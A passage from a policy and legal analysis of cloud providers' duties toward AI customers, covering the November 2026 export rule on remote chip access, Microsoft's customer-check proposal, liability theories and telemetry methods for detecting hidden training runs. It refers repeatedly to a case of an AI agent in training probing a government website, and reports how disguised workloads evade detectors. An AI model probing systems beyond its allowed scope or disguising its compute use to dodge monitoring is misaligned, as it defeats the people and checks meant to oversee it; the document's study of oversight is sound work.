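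President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place. This preserved the original basis for the proposal's identification requirement but removed the instruction behind its reporting requirement. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule on either.

California came closer to covering domestic customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models that also imposed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer wanted enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the internet addresses used for access, keep its compliance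 records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

SB 1047 applied regardless of the customer's nationality, which made it much closer to the scheme of Heim and colleagues than any federal measure was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Any rule with a compute threshold is open to that objection, including one that applies only to hosts.

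Congress has meanwhile concentrated on China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority on 12 January 2026. Existing law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before someone ships a controlled chip abroad. The bill would extend that power to a foreign person's use of the chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill.

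### The Commerce rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent access to the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre.

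The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has now narrowed that opening with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule still regulates the movement of chips, not the rental of their computing power. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are destined for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

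The location of the customer's parent matters more than the location of the data centre. A Malaysian host that lawfully bought 2,000 chips to serve local banks would need a licence if it later rented 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, because the use of the chips would have changed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export.

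"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. The host must count the compute available to these customers at one data centre or across "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that linked facilities share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a host cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across them. The firm suggests that hosts with several sites consider keeping the machines for these customers separate from the rest.

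The rule depends on what the exporter or host knows, but export law defines knowledge broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The bureau also expects chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns them.

The November rule would change the training-run case considerably if the data centre were abroad. The host could supply the company without asking who owned it under the intent test in *Cox*. Under the November rule, however, an enormous order from a new firm with shareholders in secretive jurisdictions looks like a warning that the host could not safely ignore. It would have to establish who ultimately owned the firm or risk being accused of avoiding finding out.

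Hosts that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of chips. The bureau decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social-media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

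The rule seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. Chips shipped from an American warehouse to Virginia need no export licence, so the host there can apparently still rent them to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce power over that rental too.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips released since.

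At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about ten and a half years. Training on 8-bit numbers might halve that, but no developer would wait five years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the 760-chip threshold.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and since withdrawn, had a much different threshold. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, another Wiley alert, an exception allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient because such amounts did not pose significant national security risks. That limit counts a year's purchases, while the other rule counts the capacity serving certain customers, but the difference in scale is still informative.

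| Quantity | Where it comes from | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 760 |
| 26,900,000 TPP a year | "Low" amount under the AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 |
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | Training run at the scale named in Executive Order 14110, at 40% utilisation | 32,500 |
| 10^20 operations a second | Size of cluster in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, using 16-bit numbers | 100,000 |

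A threshold of 760 chips makes sense if the aim is to deny a rival country useful computing power in general, but it is too low to single out frontier training runs. That many chips can train a much smaller model, adapt an existing one or serve a finished one to a large number of users. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly describes the purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

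The new remote-access control seems oddly targeted as a safety measure. It covers a Chinese carmaker that wants 1,000 chips to improve its driving software. But if a company with a French parent rented 100,000 chips to train a model with unknown abilities, the control would not require the host to report anything about the run.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft has asked for identity rules with a wider purpose. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that developers of AI systems should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content" (Smith (2023)). In December 2026 the company developed the idea in a five-step plan for federal legislation, which includes customer checks by cloud providers, government evaluation of advanced models, and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities (Giella (2026), *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police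 themselves*).

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for "risk-based" checks, in which providers ask more of a customer as the possible harm grows. Providers would identify anyone obtaining frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities, find out who ultimately controlled that access, and then watch for signs that someone had taken over the account, was evading the rules or was seriously misusing the service.

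The reference to capabilities extends the idea well beyond Egan and Heim's scheme. A criminal who wants to use an existing model for hacking needs only an account with access to a capable model and few restrictions, not 30,000 chips. Under Microsoft's plan, a managed model service would have to know who held such an account, even if the customer sent only a few hundred requests. This partly answers Governor Newsom's point about small but dangerous models, although someone would have to decide which capabilities are high-risk.

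Continued monitoring would also help with customers that look respectable at first. In the Medicare case, the host would have learned nothing new by verifying OpenAI's identity. If it had been monitoring for unusual activity, it might have noticed an agent repeatedly probing a government website, provided its systems could distinguish that from ordinary research traffic. This part of the proposal also requires hosts to know much more about what customers are doing than the identity check does.

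KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* adds that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would apply them to intermediaries as well. Otherwise, a customer could hide behind a reseller that rents machines from the cloud company and passes them on. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on when a provider must investigate more closely, and on minimum standards for verifying owners, monitoring, record-keeping and sharing information.

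Microsoft wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that even a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto.

### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Many people distrust a company that asks for regulation it can afford. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, thinks Microsoft's campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". A company with thousands of compliance staff can handle another set of identity checks, while a small host may have to hire people or give up its largest customers.

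Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition. The measures would apply only to providers with enough chips for frontier AI and to those providers' largest customers. When a company is about to spend $100 million, a week spent checking who owns it adds little to the total cost. Microsoft's plan also includes some relief for smaller firms. KBY Technologies reports that larger providers would share their tools with smaller ones, and Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from mandatory government testing.

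The reply from Heim and colleagues is convincing at their threshold but much less so at the November rule's threshold of 760 chips. If an H100 rents for roughly $2 an hour, a customer renting 760 of them spends about $13 million a year. Many medium-sized hosts have customers like that. These hosts must now investigate parent companies on several continents, and they could lose their supply of chips if they make a mistake.

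The November rule also treats American companies better in one respect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but waives it for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that certain reports are made. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor. The bureau says these countries present a higher risk that someone will divert the chips. That may be true, but the requirement also burdens local hosts that have never diverted any.

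A rule that applied only to rented machines would favour incumbents in another way. A new company that rents chips would have to report to its host, while an established company that trains in its own data centres would not. The new company might even have to disclose its owners and the size of its next training run to a cloud provider that sells competing models. Heim and colleagues address the unequal treatment by applying the same duties to a company's internal use of compute. Protecting the new company's information from a competitor needs a separate safeguard, such as barring the provider from passing compliance records to the staff who develop and sell its own models.

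### Whether export control can serve safety

Only one of these measures, an export rule, is now in force, and politicians present it as a way to counter China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for keeping advanced chips from America's "foremost enemy" and protecting the American lead in AI.

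A safety regulator would want to know what a model could do, how well its developer had tested it and whether anyone could steal it. The Commerce rule makes the host find out where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. A developer therefore passes or fails depending on whether its parent is in, say, Texas or Beijing, regardless of how careful the developer is. Since the result is a licence decision about chips, the government may also learn nothing about the training run.

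Export rules are also easy to change when foreign policy changes. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and the bureau has now formally withdrawn it. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export statute to impose the November rule without prior notice and comment, although the public has until January 2027 to respond. A host will be reluctant to build an expensive system for checking customers if it thinks the next administration or trade deal will make the system useless.

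Defenders of the export rule can say that it at least makes hosts do work that a safety scheme would also require. To comply, hosts have to trace beneficial owners, measure the compute each customer can use, and notice when the customer or the use changes. Egan and Heim argued similarly in 2023 that a government closing the cloud gap for military reasons should choose measures that could also address wider safety risks, and that customer records could help prepare for domestic rules. Export law also applies to American chips in foreign data centres, which an ordinary domestic safety statute would have trouble reaching.

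This is a good argument for keeping the checks, but it does not make them a safety scheme. Hosts will build their systems around the rule that requires them, so a host complying with the November rule has a reason to record that a customer's parent company is in France and collect nothing more. For a safety regulator to benefit, Congress would have to add customers from every country, including the United States, set a separate and much higher threshold for reporting training runs, and require hosts to report the kind and amount of compute used. SB 1047 shows that legislators can draft similar duties for hosts, though it did not require routine reports.

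The emphasis on China also makes an international scheme harder. Heim and colleagues think oversight through hosts can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Giella reports that Smith also considers cooperation between the United States and China especially necessary. Chinese cloud companies could run the same identity checks as American ones, but their government has little reason to make them share the results with a country that uses its own checks to keep Chinese firms away from the chips.

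## The case for liability when a host fails to take reasonable care

Under identity rules, a host that skips its checks pays a fine to the state, and the person its customer injures gets nothing. Under the most demanding view of what hosts owe, that person could recover damages if the host failed to take reasonable care and such care would have prevented the harm. She would not have to prove that the host wanted the harm to happen. She also would not need to have sent the host a notice, though an ignored warning would be good evidence of carelessness.

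### When a third party should pay

The argument is mainly economic. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He argued that liability makes sense only if ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more willing supplier.

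In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) applied this reasoning to companies that sell internet access, and argued that they should bear some liability for viruses and other malicious code that their subscribers spread. They start with the example of a delivery driver who causes an accident. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay for the harm, the law need not make his employer liable, because the two can agree by contract who inspects the van and who bears the risk. But if he has no money, the employer can leave liability with him and use his inability to pay to limit the damages, and a similar problem arises if no witness can identify him.

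Virus writers hide their tracks and could never repay damage that runs into billions of dollars. But an access provider can notice a sudden change in a subscriber's traffic, telephone the subscriber, or slow the connection.

The image app fits this argument well, since its operator is out of reach and the host can switch off its server. The Medicare intrusion fits it badly, because OpenAI is easy to find and can pay, and a developer and its cloud provider can settle in their contract who monitors what. The owner of the training run may be hard to find, but the eventual damage might exceed what even the host could pay. Lichtman and Posner admit that their argument assumes the third party is solvent, which can fail to hold when harm is catastrophic.

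They do not think the ability to prevent harm is enough to justify liability. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would probably do more harm than the crank calls.

Courts are less forgiving of a company that arranges not to know. If a supplier could escape liability by choosing a technology that stops it from controlling its customers, it would have a reason to choose that technology. Confidential computing raises this problem. It uses hardware to keep a customer's data unreadable to the host even during processing, so a host that sells it gives up part of its ability to detect abuse. But hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it, so a court should ask what the host could still have learned from its billing records and from complaints.

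### What a check has to achieve

Suppose a host has 10,000 customers and knows that one of them, but not which one, will cause $5 million of harm that the customer cannot pay for. Investigating a customer costs $500, and investigating the harmful one would prevent the harm 60% of the time. Investigating everyone would therefore cost $5 million and prevent $3 million of harm on average, which is not worth the cost.

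American judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Here the burden of the blanket check is $500 per customer, and the expected saving is 1/10,000 × $5 million × 0.6, or $300. A host that skips the check is therefore not negligent, even though one of its customers will do great damage.

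Investigating only the 500 largest customers costs $250,000, and the expected saving is still $3 million if the harmful customer is among them. If size is unrelated to harmfulness, the chance of that is only 5%, and the expected saving falls to $150,000. The investigation breaks even when the chance is about 8%.

The host needs a reason to think that its largest customers are riskier than the rest. It has one for frontier training runs, because only a large customer can afford them. Nudify apps need few chips, so a complaint or an advertisement would be a much better sign of one than the size of the account.

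Suppose the host also mistakenly refuses 2% of the 500, or ten innocent customers. Each refusal costs the host $10,000 in lost profit, and costs the customer and its users $90,000 while the customer finds another supplier. The programme now costs $1.25 million in total, and is worthwhile only if the chance that the harmful customer is among the 500 exceeds 42%.

| Whom the host checks | Innocent customers refused | Chance the harmful customer is among them | Total cost | Expected harm prevented | Net result |
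|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | None | 100% | $5,000,000 | $3,000,000 | −$2,000,000 |
| 500 largest | None | 100% | $250,000 | $3,000,000 | +$2,750,000 |
| 500 largest | None | 5% | $250,000 | $150,000 | −$100,000 |
| 500 largest | 10 | 25% | $1,250,000 | $750,000 | −$500,000 |
| 500 largest | 10 | 50% | $1,250,000 | $1,500,000 | +$250,000 |

The host bears only $350,000 of the $1.25 million cost of checking. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for all the harm its customers did, so it would start checking once the chance of harm passed 12%. Between 12% and 42%, those checks would cost society more than they save.

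A negligence rule can avoid this, because a court can count the innocent customers' losses as part of the burden of checking and conclude that the host was right not to check. But in practice, a jury will meet one injured person and hear about one bad customer, but not hear from the other 9,999.

Strict liability has the advantage of making the host's price reflect the damage its business does. Even if the host investigates everyone, $2 million of expected harm remains, and a host that had to pay for it would charge each customer about $200 more. Lichtman and Posner take this point seriously but doubt that it would justify liability for access providers by itself. A higher price would drive away some subscribers, who also bring benefits to other people that the provider cannot charge for.

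### Protection in return for reasonable steps

In the United States, Section 230 defeats many of these claims before a court considers how careful the provider was. *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) proposed protecting only a provider that "takes reasonable steps to prevent unlawful uses of its services". As with other safe harbours, a provider that failed the test would not automatically be liable.

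The standard of reasonable care would depend on the service and become stricter as technology improved. A social network with millions of posts a day cannot answer every complaint within a day or two, but it may be able to recognise copies of material it has already judged unlawful. Citron and Wittes thought Twitter would probably keep its immunity over terrorist accounts because it had removed more than 377,000 of them in six months. They expected Omegle, which paired strangers for private chats while warning that predators used the site, to lose its immunity.

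They describe the test in two ways. In one passage, the provider must show that it responded reasonably to unlawful uses in general. In another, it must have taken reasonable steps against the particular illegality the claimant complains of. Suppose a cloud company has a well-run abuse team that loses the woman's complaint about the image app. The company would pass the general test but might fail the specific one. The general test is easier for companies to plan around, but it would leave her without a remedy for an ordinary careless mistake.

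Citron and Wittes also propose a narrower amendment that would withdraw immunity only from hosts that purposefully encourage abuses such as nonconsensual pornography or that principally host such material. A small host that sought out nudify operators would lose its immunity, but a general cloud company would not.

Supporters of liability reject the objection that it would stifle new industries. They say that American carmakers had almost complete protection from claims over crash injuries through the 1960s, and that cars became much safer as that protection weakened. The comparison fits a company that designs an AI model better than one that rents out the computers it runs on, because a carmaker can redesign the car.

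Their amendment would make little difference to a claim over the Medicare intrusion, because Section 230 probably does not block that claim. The difficulty is ordinary negligence law, which would require the agency to show that the host owed a stranger a duty to control its customer. Citron and Wittes point out that landlords, shopping malls, hospitals and banks have had to pay for enabling foreseeable crimes. But many of those defendants had a relationship with the victim or controlled the place where the crime happened, whereas a cloud host has a relationship only with its customer.

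### Defective software in the European Union

European lawmakers have gone beyond negligence for defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The injured person has to prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

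The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It does not cover information, such as the text of an e-book, or services as such. But it treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer integrated the service or agreed to its integration. Live traffic data for a navigation system is one such "related service", but internet access is not.

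A cloud company that sells its own chatbot is therefore a manufacturer. The position of a managed model service depends on whose model it offers:

- If the company built the model or puts its own name on it, it is liable as the manufacturer.
- If the developer is outside the Union and the cloud company is the one that brings the model to the European market, it may be liable as an importer.
- If it merely passes on a model that is already on the market, it is probably a distributor. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the Union and it fails, within a month of the injured person's request, to name one or to name its own supplier.

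The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people release outside any business, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for its defects. A cloud company that turns a free open-weight model into a paid service could therefore be the only company an injured person can sue.

Rented servers are harder to classify. A literal reading of "related service" might include the server, since the customer's app stops working without it. Even then, the host would be liable only for a defect in the hosting. If an outage silences a medical alarm app and a patient dies, the family might have a claim against the host. The host would not be liable on this basis for lethal advice from a customer's model if the server worked properly, because nothing the host supplied was defective.

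The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data never used for work. Only individuals can claim, and an invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough. The Medicare agency therefore has no claim. The woman in the image-app case cannot find the app's maker, and her claim would be against that maker. She would also need medical evidence of psychological harm, and would have to persuade a court that an app can be defective when it does what its maker intended.

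EU member states may not make their product liability rules stricter or more lenient than EU law provides, but they can keep their own negligence law. National courts therefore still decide claims that a host carelessly supplied computing power to a plainly dangerous customer, subject to the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act.

### Whom American bills would make liable

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 to create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act* (2025), lists it as still in committee. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for designing a system carelessly or failing to give adequate warnings, and strictly liable for a system in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition. A "developer" includes anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies the system.

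A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates a system for themselves or others. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse the system. But if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer can be liable instead.

That exception could help the woman in the image-app case, because the bill covers reputational injury and emotional distress. If the operator has adapted a model and runs it through a managed model service, the operator is probably a developer and the cloud company is probably a deployer. The cloud company could then owe the woman whatever the operator would have owed if nobody can find the operator. If the operator instead runs the model on a rented server, the host seems to be neither developer nor deployer, so the exception would not help her.

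The exception rests on only half of the gatekeeper argument. It makes the deployer pay because the developer cannot, without requiring proof that the deployer could have prevented the harm. The deployer may then seek repayment from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

| Service | Product Liability Directive (EU) | AI LEAD Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Possibly liable for a defect in the hosting; not for a customer's defective model | Probably outside the bill |
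| Managed model service | Manufacturer, importer or distributor, depending on the model's origin and branding | Probably a deployer, liable in the developer's place if the developer cannot answer |
| Provider's own chatbot | Manufacturer | Developer |

Later proposals concentrate on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That wording describes the Medicare intrusion almost exactly, and under it the agency would not need to argue about the host's liability. A CLAIM Act proposed by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for outsiders to bring claims against developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators want a duty of care for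 "AI firms" in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That duty would apply to cloud providers only if the definition of an AI firm included them.

Starting with developers makes sense because they know most about their models and can change them. It also avoids some duplication. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises earlier scholars for imagining a single gatekeeper when lawyers, bankers and accountants often work on the same deal and depend on one another. Likewise, if a host and a model developer were both liable for an app maker's conduct, each might pay for the same investigation, or each might assume that the other had done it. But a rule limited to developers fails when nobody can find the developer, which is when the economic argument for third-party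 liability is strongest.

### Investors, co-designers and resellers

A cloud company may also be its customer's partner, as Microsoft is OpenAI's. Under the economic argument, whether it should then owe a greater duty of care depends on what harm the partnership enables it to prevent.

Owning shares in a customer does little on its own to change a host's liability. Company law normally protects shareholders from liability for the company's wrongs, and a passive investor cannot stop a model from causing harm. However, a host with a large stake may receive safety reports that an ordinary host never sees, and a court could fairly judge it by what it learned from them. Such a host also has more to lose if the customer has to stop work, so a court should be sceptical if the host knew of a danger and did nothing.

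Joint design is a better reason for extra liability, because the cloud company's engineers then make some of the choices that cause or prevent harm. If a cloud partner had helped to design the training system behind the Medicare intrusion, it could have asked whether the agent needed open access to the internet and suggested limiting the agent to approved sites. Nobody would expect a company that had only rented out the machines to ask that. The claimant would still have to identify a design choice that made a foreseeable accident more likely, because designing a powerful computer for a customer is not careless in itself.

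The case for liability is clearest when the cloud company resells the customer's model, because it puts the product on the market, sets the price and can withdraw the product. Both the Directive and the AI LEAD Act already give the company responsibilities in that role, whether or not it owns shares in the customer.

A cloud company that becomes liable by reviewing its partner's safety work may prefer not to review it, a problem similar to the one in *Prodigy*. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by treating a review as evidence of care, while expecting the company to act on any serious problems it finds. They could also reject ignorance as an excuse when a cloud company in the same position would normally have asked.

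### Over-deterrence and concentration

Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, worried that access providers facing liability would exclude too many users, such as the ten innocent customers in the example, because providers do not receive the full value of the activity they police. Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses benefit people who do not pay them. A restaurant brings customers to the shops next door, yet no one proposes to stop enforcing the health code against the restaurant. If liability drives out customers whom society wants to keep, Lichtman and Posner would subsidise those customers.

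The restaurant comparison is fair, but a legislature that adopted the liability without the subsidy would cause the exclusions that Hamdani feared.

Another way to reduce refusals is to let hosts report their doubts about customers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a plan by Gadinis and Mangels that would require gatekeepers to report clients' suspected wrongdoing to regulators but not to stop it. But the plan would add this duty to existing liability, so a cloud host that reported a customer and kept serving it might still be sued. The host would probably refuse the customer anyway unless reporting also gave it some protection.

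#### Insurance

A host could insure itself against claims of negligence, or require risky customers to carry insurance. In the example, the expected loss is $500 per customer, so insuring each customer would cost $500 plus the insurer's expenses. Insurance would compensate the victim without making the host decide who is dangerous.

But insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which rules out cover for the nudify operator's own conduct. They also avoid risks that could produce many losses at once. Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers of their day refused substantial cover for viruses and worms for that reason, and a flaw in one popular model could cause harm through thousands of customers at the same time. For victims who cannot recover from anyone, the Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A scheme paid for by hosts could compensate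 victims of untraceable customers, but a flat levy would give no individual host a reason to be careful.

#### Caps

A limit on damages would make the risk easier to insure and weaken the incentive to turn people away. With a cap of $1.4 million, the host in the example would start checking at a 42% chance, the point where checking begins to benefit society. But no legislature will have such exact figures, and the victim would bear the other $3.6 million. The Directive forbids caps for defective products because they would undermine the protection of injured people. Caps are easier to defend for a host that was merely careless than for one that ignored a clear warning.

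#### A defence for audited care

Lawmakers could also protect a host that follows a published standard and passes an independent audit. Hosts would then know in advance how much checking is enough, and courts would rely less on hindsight. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, lets a court consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations but still find its product defective.

Auditors whom hosts choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. They are gatekeepers themselves, and accountants' failures to stop fraud were among Kraakman's original concerns. A sensible compromise would be to presume that an audited host took reasonable care unless the claimant shows that it ignored a specific warning. The woman whose complaint went unanswered could still sue, but someone who argued only that the host should have investigated one more customer would usually lose.

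#### Small hosts

Lawyers, auditors and insurance cost a small host more per customer than they cost Amazon, so a duty of care could strengthen the largest companies. The duty would also give them more power over their customers. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already make large firms inspect and punish the businesses they deal with, and warns that a badly designed system creates unaccountable authority. Citron and Wittes's flexible standard would help small hosts, because a court could expect less of a host with 50 customers than of one with a million. Customers would also need a way to challenge a refusal of service, which negligence law does not give them.

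Small hosts are a further problem for the theory, because a host with few assets has little to fear from a $5 million judgment. It can accept customers that careful companies reject, then go bankrupt if a customer causes a disaster. The injured person is then no better off than if she had sued the customer. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but the small hosts that a flexible standard is meant to protect would find the premiums hardest to afford.

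## What cloud providers can see of their customers' AI work

A duty of reasonable care requires a host to act on what it knows or could find out with reasonable effort, and a notice rule requires it to judge whether a complaint is true. Both assume that the host can see some of what its customers do. On rented servers, it can see a good deal about how much computing a customer does but very little about what the computing is for.

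### What the host records

Heim and colleagues compiled an inventory of the data hosts collect, using privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. Hosts typically collect the customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the IP address, device and time of each login. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake the record of which chips they rented and for how long, because the host produces it for billing. To keep the data centre running, the host also measures power use, traffic between machines, and data going in and out. Some hosts record how busy each chip and its memory are.

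Hosts don't normally collect the customer's code, training data or model weights, and they design their systems to prevent employees from casually inspecting that material. In a managed model service, however, the provider's own software handles every request.

| Information | Rented servers | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of use | Type and number of chips, and hours | Number and length of requests |
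| Network traffic | Volume, timing and addresses; the content is usually encrypted | The same, plus the content of requests |
| Power use and chip activity | Power, yes; chip activity at some hosts | Yes, but many customers may share the chips |
| Which model is running | Usually not | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only what the customer uploads to adapt a model |
| Requests and outputs | No | Yes, at least while processing them |
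| Identity of the end users | Usually not | Usually not |

If the maker of the image app used a managed model service, the provider could notice that nearly every request contained a photograph of a clothed person and an instruction to undress them. A host that only rented out servers would see a few busy chips and traffic to many addresses, much as it would if the customer ran a virtual fitting room for a clothes shop. But the host can also read any advertising on the customer's public website without invading anyone's privacy.

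### Telling training from running a model

Training a large model and running a finished one use the machines differently. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) lists signs a host could look for. During training, large numbers of chips exchange data with one another at high speed and communicate little with the outside world. A finished model sends answers to many different addresses, can run on small groups of chips in separate buildings, and is often less busy at night.

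Early tests of automatic classification were encouraging but rather artificial. Heim and colleagues cite one classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but warn that researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

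In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip. They took nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which contains the customer's code or data. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

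Those rates apply to 30-second stretches. A customer that serves a model all day produces 2,880 of them, so about 88 would be mistaken for training. A host would have to judge the whole day and flag the account only if most of it looked like training. This works if the mistakes are scattered at random, but not if a customer's lawful software constantly resembles training.

Accuracy also falls when customers disguise what they are doing. The classifier averaged 92.2% against unfamiliar kinds of disguise, but only 43% to 87% against the hardest, whose designers knew how it worked. When the disguised training used several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, but the largest of these tests used eight chips, and the company in the training-run case rents 30,000.

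All these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud host is fairly well placed to ensure this because it owns the machines. A regulator watching a company that trains in its own data centre would have to trust the company's readings or take its own. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to use the method.

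*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that measures power where it enters the facility. The method detects training by its rhythm, in which the chips compute and then pause to combine their results, about once a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It still detected at least 87% of runs over a day when the operator used the best disguise the researchers found, and in small-scale tests that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. However, none of the measurements came from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm.

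None of these methods can identify a harmful purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as unsolved whether usage data could reveal that a running model is taking part in a cyberattack. The Medicare intrusion would have been a hard case because the agent was in internal training or evaluation but was sending requests to outside websites, which, by Heim and Egan's signs, would suggest a finished model.

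The distinction between training a model and running it may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look alike, and that models gain more of their ability from compute spent while they run. Much recent training already consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, so a large share of the training work is running the model.

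### Estimating total operations

A host can estimate how much compute a customer used more easily than it can tell what the compute was for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that hosts report each customer's total to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor twice a year, using this formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

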